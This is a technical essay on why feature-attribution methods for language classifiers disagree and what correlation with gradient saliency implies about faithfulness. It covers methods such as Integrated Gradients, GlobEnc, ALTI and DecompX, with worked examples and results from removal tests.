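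Low agreement can come from noise in the statistic, from methods that measure different things, or from errors in the scores. These causes call for different responses, but a correlation coefficient alone does not distinguish between them.

### Noise from unimportant words

Heatmaps can look similar or conflict when the average τ is near zero. In Neely and colleagues' heatmaps of a film-review sentence, the explanations for DistilBERT look much alike. All the methods except Integrated Gradients highlight "technically", yet the average τ is 0.01. As in long reviews, τ depends mostly on how the methods rank the unimportant words. If two methods rank the same word first in a twenty-token sentence but order the rest at random, the expected τ is just 0.10, even though both heatmaps show the same dark word. In a second example, from MNLI, the average τ is 0.05, but the methods highlight different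 words.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend Pearson's r for this reason. In their example, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", one method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the six other words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the others scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Kendall's τ between the two methods is −0.43, while r is 0.99. But r is high only because of "great", and for the other six words alone it is −1. In a longer text, one dominant word could keep r high even if the methods disagree about the second and third most important words.

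In their experiments on the same two kinds of model, r was consistently higher than τ. Much of the difference is a matter of scale. For normally distributed scores,

r = sin(πτ/2)

so r exceeds τ at any value between 0 and 1, even without noise. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the BiLSTM, τ was 0.35 on SST. The formula then predicts an r of 0.52, and the measured value was 0.54. On the much longer IMDB reviews, τ was 0.28, which predicts 0.43, but r was 0.60. Unimportant words thus seem to depress τ in long texts and hardly at all in short ones. They do not explain the results for DistilBERT, where r for the same two methods was only 0.20 to 0.27.

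Another way to reduce the noise is to compare only the highest-ranked words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied how the number of words affects the result. If two methods each select k words and have c of them in common, their measure, agreement@k, is

k / (2k − c)

The score is 0.5 if the two methods' selections don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. If each method selects four words and they have two in common, the score is 0.67.

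One study applied six methods, including the plain gradient and gradient × input, to a DistilBERT model trained on SNLI. Krishna and colleagues had found that gradient methods agreed best with one another on news texts, but in this study two masking methods, LIME and Partition SHAP, agreed best. Every comparison that involved gradient × input or Integrated Gradients was in the group with the lowest agreement.

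Because a fixed k can cut off a word that scores almost as highly as the last one included, Kamp and colleagues let k vary. Their rule selects each word that scores higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence's average. For gradient × input, this raised agreement by 0.10 over k = 1, but by only 0.02 over k = 4, the average number of words that human annotators had marked. It brought no improvement over values of k above 5.

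Even these gains need a check against chance, because agreement tends to rise as methods select more words. The variable rule selected an average of 6.8 words for gradient × input and 4.6 for the plain gradient. In a follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) shuffled each method's scores within a sentence and compared them with the originals. For the plain gradient, the shuffled scores reached 0.56, and agreement with the other methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. For gradient × input, the figures were 0.59 and 0.56 to 0.60. Gradient × input, one of the usual reference scores, therefore agreed with other methods about as well as its own shuffled copy did. But when Kamp and colleagues changed the selection rule to use the average of a sentence's positive scores instead of the average of all its scores, every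 method beat its shuffled copy.

### Methods that measure different quantities

Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The gradient ranks a above b, because the derivatives are 3 and 1. Gradient × input ranks b above a, because the products are 0.3 and 2. The derivatives measure the effect of a small change in each input, while the products measure how much each input adds to the output compared with setting it to zero.

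The same split appears in trained models. On the reoffending data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Although researchers call both the plain gradient and gradient × input "gradient saliency", the two disagreed strongly.

Some of this disagreement in text is about which word of a phrase to select. Kamp and colleagues examined determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had marked as important. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99 per cent of cases. In about half of those, gradient × input selected the determiner, and the two methods seldom selected both words. When they counted phrases instead of words, average agreement over all the methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while chance agreement rose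 only from 0.54 to 0.57. A moderator looking for the passage that led a model to flag a post might find either explanation adequate, but the difference between them would lower a rank correlation over words.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) gives a general explanation of why attribution methods disagree. It shows that eight popular methods all approximate the model around the input with a simpler function, but differ in which altered inputs count as nearby and how they measure the approximation's error. The size of the neighbourhood doesn't matter in a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere. If the model is strongly curved, however, an approximation that works well for tiny changes can be poor when whole words are removed. This may partly explain why agreement falls as models become more complex.

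Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to five choices that methods make, often without stating them:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the baseline for comparison;
- the path from the baseline to the input;
- the distribution of altered inputs;
- the quantity that the method passes back through the network.

They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. If the methods still disagree when a researcher holds these choices fixed, the disagreement can't be due to the methods answering different questions.

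### Errors in the scores

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP should largely agree, since both are meant to estimate Shapley values. Neely and colleagues found an average Kendall's τ between them of 0.47 on the BiLSTM and 0.09 on DistilBERT. Attention flow should agree with them too, because other researchers have argued that it also gives Shapley values, but its mean τ with the two SHAP methods on DistilBERT ranges from 0.02 to 0.23. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the methods are not interchangeable, but two methods that estimate the same quantity with the same baseline can't both be accurate if they rank the tokens almost independently.

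Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are a similar case. Both divide up the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline, and Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the steps between inputs are small. We would therefore expect the two methods to agree closely, as they do on the BiLSTM. Their agreement falls to 0.05 on DistilBERT, which suggests that at least one of them approximates its intended quantity badly in a transformer, but we can't tell which from this result.

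Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for error more directly, using tasks that no model can solve. They trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on random sequences of twenty tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. No position or punctuation mark carried information about the label, so over many sequences each should have received the highest score about equally often. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient very often gave the highest score to the first position. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but gave the highest score to full stops more often than to commas. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

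A model trained on random labels still bases its output on something, possibly the first token. The bias could then be in the model, and the gradient would be measuring it correctly. But the methods can't all be correct, because they gave different distributions for the same trained models.

A method that disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong. In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues argued that a result confirmed by different means is more likely to be right, and speculated that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful of their six methods. But they warned that some methods correlate by design, which gives a family of similar methods extra weight in the majority. The majority also changes with the methods and data. Among the methods that Neely and colleagues tested on DistilBERT, judging by agreement would favour rollout.

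### Training models so that methods agree

Agreement also depends on the model, and a developer can raise it without changing any attribution method. Jukić and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes the distance between each hidden vector and the embedding of its word. On DistilBERT, this raised the mean r between methods from 0.28 to 0.60 on SST and from 0.36 to 0.51 on IMDB, with little change in accuracy. These averages include pairs of methods that share an algorithm, so they are not comparable with Neely and colleagues' means. The penalty that Mohankumar and colleagues used to keep hidden vectors apart made almost no difference for DistilBERT on SST.

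Jukić and colleagues infer that entangled hidden vectors cause much of the disagreement. The experiment supports this for the penalised models, but higher agreement does not show that the explanations became more accurate. A model that keeps each hidden vector close to its own word may simply behave more like a sum of separate word contributions, and many attribution formulas give similar rankings for such a sum.

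They found that methods agree less on texts that a model learns easily, although they had expected the opposite. On SST, the mean r was 0.24 for sentences that the model classified correctly in every round of training and 0.36 for those on which its predictions varied. They suggest that an easy text contains many sufficient clues, so small changes to any one of them barely affect the output and give the methods little information. If so, a test set full of easy texts will lower the measured agreement between any two methods.

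*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanations a training objective. This may give users more consistent heatmaps, but agreement is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness when a developer has trained for it.

### Measurements on generative models

Recent work on text generators suggests that two models examined with the same method may appear more alike than one model examined with two methods. Maiorca and colleagues applied their average attention score to 67 open models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. The Spearman correlation between each model's token scores and the consensus of the other models on the same document averaged 0.87. For a gradient score computed in 16 models, the average was 0.77. Both figures exceed the correlation of 0.635 between attention and derivatives within Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gap is partly artificial, because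 a consensus averages out the noise of individual models. How well the methods would agree about a single next token is also unknown.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related task, in which methods score training examples instead of input tokens. It compares twelve language model attribution methods based on gradients, internal representations, embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed closely, but methods of different types were not reliable substitutes. The paper recommends measuring a new method's agreement with existing ones to identify its type.

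## What a correlation with saliency implies about faithfulness

Modarressi and colleagues reported GlobEnc's correlation with gradient saliency as a measure of its faithfulness. This assumes that saliency is faithful and that a method that agrees with a faithful method is faithful too. The second assumption can fail even if saliency is fairly faithful. Two quantities can each correlate positively with a third without correlating positively with each other, as R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains.

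### A bound on the missing correlation

For a single text, let a be the correlation between a candidate method's scores and saliency, and b the correlation between saliency and the true ranking of the tokens. Let c be the correlation between the candidate method and the true ranking. Researchers measure a, but c is what they want to know. The three numbers always satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

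The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves this and shows that no narrower range holds in general. The proof, like *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019), treats each set of scores as an arrow. It subtracts the mean from each set and rescales the arrow to length one, so the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between the candidate method and the truth can't be larger than the sum of the angles they each make with saliency, or smaller than the difference between those angles. For Spearman's ρ, the arrows consist of ranks instead of scores.

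On SST-2, GlobEnc's average correlation with saliency was 0.77. Nobody knows b, the correlation between saliency and the tokens' true importance, but suppose it is 0.6. These correlations are the cosines of 39.6 and 53.1 degrees. GlobEnc's correlation with true importance could then be anywhere from −0.05, the cosine of the angles' sum (92.8 degrees), to 0.97, the cosine of their difference (13.5 degrees). Its ranking could therefore be almost perfect or no better than a random order.

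The lower limit on c is above zero only if a² + b² exceeds 1. If a is 0.77, b must be at least 0.64. If a and b are equal, both must exceed 0.71 to guarantee that c is positive, and reach 0.87 to guarantee that c is at least 0.5.

A method can correlate well with saliency and still be unfaithful, even if saliency correlates with the true order of importance. Suppose the true order in "what a waste of time" is "waste", "time", "what", "of", "a". Saliency ranks the words "time", "what", "waste", "a", "of", which has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the true order. A candidate method ranks them "time", "what", "a", "of", "waste". This ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with saliency but −0.1 with the true order, and it puts the most important word last.

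The bound applies to each text separately and also to averages over the same texts, because joining the texts' arrows end to end gives longer arrows whose cosine is the average correlation. But a range for the average doesn't apply to single texts. If b is 0.6, c can be anywhere from −0.22 to 1.00 on a sentence where GlobEnc's correlation with saliency is 0.65, and from 0.17 to 0.90 on one where it is 0.89.

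Kendall's τ has a tighter bound, because the share of word pairs that two rankings order differently behaves like a distance. For positive a and b,

a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − b|

so a positive c is certain only if a and b add up to more than 1. Most of the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported for BiLSTMs were below 0.5, so b would have to be above 0.5 before they guaranteed anything.

Low correlations are just as hard to interpret. If a candidate method's Spearman correlation with saliency is only 0.2 and b is 0.6, c can still be as high as 0.90. If b were 0.95, c could be at most 0.50. Rejecting a method because it disagrees with saliency therefore requires strong evidence that saliency is accurate.

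In practice, a and b usually come from different experiments. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how high two correlations must be to guarantee a chosen level for the third, and considers what this means for variables measured in separate studies. The case for GlobEnc also combines separate studies, since Modarressi and colleagues measured its agreement with saliency themselves and cited other work for the faithfulness of gradient × input. But the bound applies only when a and b describe the same model and texts, and a saliency formula that works well on one classifier may work badly on another.

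### Why a perfect method can lose

A method that reproduces the true ranking exactly has a correlation of b with saliency. If b is 0.6, this perfect method scores 0.6, while GlobEnc scores 0.77 and a method that copies saliency, including its errors, scores 1. Choosing the method with the highest correlation would therefore mean choosing the copy over the perfect method.

The following table gives the possible values of c for different values of a, with b fixed at 0.6:

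| Correlation with saliency (a) | Lowest possible c | Highest possible c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A higher correlation with saliency rules out the worst outcomes. Once a passes b, further increases also rule out the best ones, and the range narrows until the method is exactly as faithful as saliency.

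To be worth using in place of saliency, a method has to correct some of saliency's errors. We can separate this from mere agreement by writing

c = ab + h√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where h, a number from −1 to 1, is the partial correlation between the candidate method and the truth after removing what each shares with saliency. It is high when the candidate method departs from saliency in the same direction as the truth does. If a is 0.77 and b is 0.6, the candidate method is more accurate than saliency only if h is above 0.27. The measured correlation gives the size of the departures but no information about h.

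If the departures point in a random direction, h is zero on average and the expected value of c is ab. The LessWrong post proves this for arrows drawn at random from all directions. For GlobEnc, ab would be 0.46, so the correlation with saliency would be evidence of some faithfulness, but less than saliency's own 0.6. A developer who knew only these correlations should therefore use saliency itself. The same holds for any a below 1 and any positive b.

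### The difficulty of establishing the first premise

Researchers need some other test of saliency to estimate b. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that each of the usual tests relies on a faulty inference.

Comparing attribution scores with the words human annotators marked assumes that the model decides as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64 per cent of the time. For many of those answers, a faithful attribution might give the question little weight, which an annotator would count as a mistake.

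Another test checks whether a method gives similar scores to texts that mean the same thing. A change in scores may only mean that the model relied on different words. To show this, Ju and colleagues built a sentiment classifier in two stages. The first stage selects a fifth of the words and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone, so the experimenter knows which words the model used. For 31.8 per cent of the sentences, they could make the classifier select an entirely different set of words by replacing a tenth of the words, without changing the meaning or the prediction. A method that gave both versions the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them.

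Correlation with saliency uses one attribution method as the ground truth for another. Ju and colleagues find the same fault in removal tests, since masking one token and measuring the change in output is itself an attribution method, leave-one-out. They could make any of three methods rank first by changing how the test altered the text. They suggest that researchers work on making such tests less misleading instead of trying to improve scores on them.

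Their argument leaves b without an agreed value, so we cannot infer anything definite about c from a correlation with saliency. Their argument also weakens any attempt to reject saliency's results on the basis of a removal test. Still, removal tests measure how the model's output changes when it is run on the altered text, so a large and consistent difference between two methods on these tests is worth taking seriously.

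### ALTI and DecompX

Two later methods do much better than GlobEnc in removal tests. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI. Like GlobEnc, it splits the output of each attention block into one vector per token and combines the layers by rollout. The two methods differ in how they turn a vector into a score. GlobEnc uses its length, while ALTI uses its closeness to the block's output y. If t is a token's vector, its score before rescaling is

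max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 3), (4, −4) and (−4, 4). The output is their sum, (3, 3). The second and third vectors are the longest, so a method based on length ranks those tokens highest, although they cancel each other completely. ALTI gives the first token a score of 6 and the others zero. Summing absolute values also gives less weight than squaring does to the few dimensions with extremely large values.

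Ferrando and colleagues measured ALTI's comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). For BERT on SST-2, ALTI's comprehensiveness was 0.317, compared with 0.199 for the L2 norm of gradient × input, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. On the longer Yelp reviews, the scores were 0.255, 0.081, 0.118 and 0.076, in the same order. ALTI also had or tied for the best sufficiency score on all four datasets. On average, it beat Integrated Gradients, the strongest gradient method, by 58 per cent on comprehensiveness and 38 per cent on sufficiency.

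*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), a later replacement for GlobEnc by the same group, keeps a separate vector for every input token throughout the network and never reduces it to a single number between layers. At each layer, the model's vector at a position is the sum of one vector per input token. DecompX passes each of these through the next layer using the model's actual attention weights, and the results still add up to the model's own vector.

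The feed-forward networks, which GlobEnc leaves out, apply a nonlinear function f to each number x. DecompX replaces f with a straight line through the origin whose slope is f(x)/x. Suppose x is 2, made up of 3 from "waste" and −1 from "time". BERT's function turns 2 into 1.95, so the slope is 0.977. The two parts become 2.93 and −0.98, which still add up to 1.95. There are other ways to divide the result, but DecompX uses this one because it is simple and keeps the sum exact.

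Layers also add constants, called biases, which don't come from any token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens, giving larger shares to tokens whose parts are long and closely aligned with it. Finally, it passes the parts through the classification head, the layers that turn the CLS vector into logits. Each token gets a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to that class's logit.

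If we freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the slopes at the values they take on a text, the model becomes linear. A token's DecompX score is then the signed dot product of its embedding and the gradient in that frozen model, apart from the token's share of the biases. Ordinary gradient × input instead differentiates through all of these quantities.

The group evaluated DecompX with removal tests instead of correlation with saliency. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different shares of masked tokens. This average is their AOPC, and a higher value is better. They ran the tests on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, which they had also used for GlobEnc, and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

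| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
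| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

GlobEnc scores slightly below gradient × input on all four datasets, as we would expect of an imperfect approximation to it. DecompX scores twice as high as gradient × input on SST-2 and clearly higher on the other three. If DecompX had ranked the tokens as gradient × input does, it would have masked the same ones and their scores would be equal. Its whole lead therefore comes from ranking tokens differently from saliency, and every such difference lowers its correlation with saliency.

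ALTI's results are less consistent. It outperforms gradient × input on SST-2 and HateXplain but does worse on MNLI and QNLI, the two tasks with paired texts. Ferrando and colleagues had not tested ALTI on paired texts.

DecompX also did best when the test kept the top-ranked tokens instead of masking them. With only a tenth of the tokens left, the SST-2 classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9 per cent by 2.6 percentage points with DecompX, 7.3 with the next best method and 15.6 with the best gradient method. In a third test, Modarressi and colleagues trained a new classifier on only the top 20 per cent of tokens. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 92.2 per cent with tokens selected by DecompX and 67.2 per cent with tokens selected by gradient × input. This last test favours DecompX, because words selected for supporting the predicted label can reveal that label to the new classifier.

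Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated part of the comparison on a different model, a version of RoBERTa adapted to long texts. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SST-2 for attention, rollout, gradient × input, ALTI, and DecompX with and without its classification head. ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best.

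Researchers have since applied the same approach to large language models. *DePass* (2025), which also splits the model's internal vectors into parts, masks the highest-scoring tokens in one test and restores only those tokens in another. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, in tests of factual knowledge, reading comprehension and sentiment. Each paper includes gradient × input among its baselines.

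### Scores without signs or classes

The comparison with DecompX puts gradient methods at a disadvantage because Modarressi and colleagues used L2 norms for them, which discard the sign. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "charming" and "dull" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Masking "charming" lowers the probability to 0.40, and masking "dull" raises it to 0.97. An unsigned method may rank "dull" first because it has a large effect. The test then records a drop of −0.17, whereas a signed method that ranks "charming" first gets a drop of 0.40.

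Without its classification head, DecompX also loses the signs of its scores, because the scores are then the lengths of vectors. Its AOPC on SST-2 falls from 0.627 to 0.288, which is below gradient × input and even GlobEnc. Its lead over gradient × input nearly vanishes on QNLI and HateXplain and remains clear only on MNLI. Much of DecompX's advantage therefore comes from giving signed scores for a particular class. A signed dot product of gradient and embedding would also give signed, class-specific scores, so including it would have shown how much of the remaining gap is due to the gradient itself.

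GlobEnc and the reference score in its original evaluation were both unsigned, so neither distinguished a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. The correlation between them couldn't reveal this shared limitation.

GlobEnc and ALTI also ignore the classification head, which Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of ALTI. Replacing the head's weights with random numbers would change most predictions but leave every GlobEnc and ALTI score the same. A correlation with unsigned saliency can't detect this limitation on SST-2 if the gradients are those of the class probability, because the saliency scores, like those of GlobEnc and ALTI, are then the same for both classes.

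In one example from MNLI, the model predicted that the first sentence entailed the second. GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words "or bolted". DecompX, which scores words separately for each label, showed that those words mattered for "contradiction" and not for the predicted label. Yet GlobEnc's correlation with saliency was about as high on MNLI as on SST-2, so giving all three labels the same explanation hardly lowered its correlation.

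### Whether one true ranking exists

Everything so far assumes that each text has a true ranking of its tokens, which Neely and colleagues doubt. They argue that evaluating methods by their agreement tacitly assumes a single ideal explanation that every method should recover, even though a ranking of tokens may capture only a small part of what the model does. Several rankings could then be equally faithful. In their earlier paper, they describe these as different compressions of the same behaviour.

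The problem is clearest with pairs of texts. If one sentence says a shop is open and another says it is closed, the contradiction depends on "open" and "closed" together. Neely and colleagues ask which of two such words is more important, and there seems to be no good answer. They point out that datasets of human explanations usually mark words as relevant or irrelevant, or use free text, and seldom rank every word.

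On its own, a tie of this kind lowers a correlation only slightly. If two rankings of eight words differ only in the order of the top two, their Spearman correlation is still 0.98. The objection is stronger when a method and saliency measure different things, because a low correlation between them is then no reason to call either one unfaithful.

Neely and colleagues use the objection to explain their own results. They write that if there were one ideal ranking, they would have to conclude from the low agreement they found that at most one of their methods comes near it. The average τ between methods was 0.11 for DistilBERT. The bound for Kendall's τ implies that, of two methods with that level of agreement, at most one could have a τ above 0.555 with a true ranking. A τ of 0.555 means ordering 78 per cent of word pairs correctly. Neely and colleagues instead reject the assumption of an ideal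 ranking, although errors in the scores could also explain the low agreement.

A researcher can avoid the problem by defining the quantity to be ranked. If a token's true importance is defined as the fall in the predicted class's probability when the mask token replaces it, then each text has one correct ranking, apart from ties, and anyone can compute it by running the model. The researcher can then measure c directly, without using saliency. Saliency serves as a stand-in for the true ranking only when nobody has defined that ranking, and in that case b has no definite value.

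In their 2021 paper, Neely and colleagues recommended using established diagnostic tests instead of agreement. In their 2022 paper, they recommended combining such tests with trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task. However, checking against intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Legitimate uses of agreement

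Agreement between methods can still provide evidence of faithfulness if their errors are independent. Suppose that three methods have nothing in common except that each partly reflects the truth. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their own correlations with the truth, so three measured correlations are enough to work out how accurate each method is. If the candidate method has a correlation of 0.6 with saliency and 0.4 with leave-one-out, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, then

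c² = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.48

and c is about 0.69. The estimate needs no answer key, but it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If half of the 0.6 came from a shared formula, the correct input would be 0.3, and c would be only 0.49.

The methods in this debate are rarely independent. GlobEnc is partly a gradient calculation, and the dot product of gradient and embedding approximates a form of leave-one-out. Methods can also share a bias, such as favouring rare words or the beginning of a text, and the calculation would count that bias as part of the truth. The LessWrong post similarly says that its estimate of ab is useful only to someone who knows nothing about what produces the two correlations.

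A safer use is to compare versions of one method. They share most of their design, so a large change in correlation points to the component that differs. Modarressi and colleagues found that GlobEnc's correlation with saliency fell sharply when they included the first layer normalisation without the second. Ferrando and colleagues' removal tests cover both versions, so they provide a check on this result. Adding the second normalisation raised BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.174 on SST-2, from 0.148 to 0.207 on IMDB and from 0.082 to 0.118 on Yelp, but lowered it from 0.273 to 0.251 on a task about singular and plural verbs.

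So in three cases out of four, the better version had the higher correlation with saliency. But the change in correlation was a poor guide to the size of the improvement. On SST-2, the correlation rose from −0.21 to 0.77, while comprehensiveness rose by only 0.04. Rollout's correlation on that dataset was −0.24, nearly the same as that of the version with one normalisation, but its comprehensiveness was only about half as high.

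Correlation is also the right measure when the aim is to approximate saliency itself. A developer may want scores close to the gradient's without computing the gradient, and then a correlation of 0.77 directly describes how good the substitute is. Ordinary saliency already takes little compute, so GlobEnc is more useful as a substitute for the derivatives between hidden vectors, which are much slower to compute. DecompX and ALTI can also require a lot of compute. Ferreira and colleagues restricted one of their datasets to short texts because both methods took too long or ran out of memory on long ones.

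Agreement can also reveal approximation errors, as it did for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Neely and colleagues say that agreement "can still be informative" about how a method's theoretical properties work out in practice.

Ferreira and colleagues instead use correlation to test whether training has changed what a model relies on. They trained sentiment classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed attention in the top layer towards the words that annotators had marked. The match between attention scores and annotations then rose from 35.6 to 78.6, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. If the model had come to rely on those words, other attribution methods should also have matched the annotations better. But the match for gradient × input stayed at about 51 and for DecompX at about 58, while ALTI's rose only from 59.0 to 64.5.

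They also applied each method to models trained with and without the penalty and correlated the two sets of scores. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points. For methods other than attention, the correlations were mostly no lower for the penalised models than for the ordinary ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the training had changed the attention weights in the top layer without changing what the model relied on, probably because the model did the relevant computation in lower layers. Each correlation compares two models' scores from the same method, so no method has to be the standard for judging another.

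## Where gradients misdescribe what a model uses

Nobody knows how well saliency matches the true importance of the tokens in a model such as BERT. But in a formula small enough to check by hand, a researcher can see what the output depends on and find several ways that saliency goes wrong. Some of these errors affect every gradient score, while others affect only certain reductions or outputs and can be avoided by choosing a different version of saliency.

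### Small changes and whole words

A gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding by a tiny amount. But a vocabulary is finite, and no other word's embedding is that close to the embedding of "waste". Reading the gradient as the word's contribution therefore assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the replacement word's embedding. Liu and colleagues note, among the limitations of their gradient scores for large language models, that the scores describe a model only near the actual input.

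The rate can mislead even when the output is almost a straight line:

y = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Here y never differs from x by more than 0.01, so moving x from 1 to 0 lowers y by about 1. But the slope swings between −9 and 11, and at x = 1 it is 6.6. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues list this erratic behaviour, known as shattering, as one of two known faults of gradient scores. Averaging the slope over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, would largely remove it in this example.

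Even in a linear model, gradient × input measures the effect of only one kind of removal, replacing the embedding with zeros. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 1). Replacing the embedding with zeros lowers the output by 3. Replacing it with a placeholder whose embedding is (3, 1) raises the output by 1. A leave-one-out test that uses the placeholder would disagree with gradient × input, although both calculations are correct.

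### Saturation and redundancy

The other fault is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A gradient can be zero even when the whole output is due to the input. One example is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. As x rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although y would be 0 if x were 0. Taking the gradient's norm or its product with the embedding still gives a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a requirement called Sensitivity, which rules out such scores. If two inputs differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.

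Leave-one-out handles this case correctly, since setting x to 0 lowers y by 1. It fails when two inputs can each do the job alone:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "dull" and x₂ be 1 if it contains "boring", and let y be the evidence for a negative label. When both words are present, y is 1 and both gradients are zero. Deleting either word alone leaves y at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are also zero. Deleting both words lowers y to 0.

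If the formula also includes a minor word, "plot", as x₃, so that the output is y + 0.1x₃, gradients and leave-one-out both give "dull" and "boring" a score of 0 and "plot" a score of 0.1. Their rank correlation is 1, even though both rank the least important word first. Jain and Wallace used these two methods as references and pointed to their agreement, but redundancy can produce such agreement by causing the same error in both. Reviews often contain several sufficient clues, so this kind of redundancy is probably common. Only a method that changes both words at once can detect it.

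Saturation at the end of a classifier does less harm, because with two classes it shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor. Saturation inside the network can flatten the response to some tokens but not others, so a decisive word can rank below a trivial one. This can happen in BERT even though its activation function is smooth and the slope is seldom exactly zero, because the slope is very small over much of the function's range.

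### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for saturation is Integrated Gradients, which collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of the kth input is

(xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xₖ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, the score of a token is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

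In the example with "dull" and "boring", with (0, 0) as the baseline, the line to the input (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α), where y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5, and each word scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between y at the input and y at the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds for Integrated Gradients and guarantees Sensitivity.

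Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the scores within 5 per cent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking the total against that value.

The scores depend on the baseline. For the same formula and the same input, three baselines give three different explanations:

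| Baseline | y at the baseline | Score of "dull" | Score of "boring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Each row satisfies completeness, so checking the total cannot show which baseline is right. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They acknowledge that this vector isn't a valid input to a text model. Neely and colleagues used padding tokens instead.

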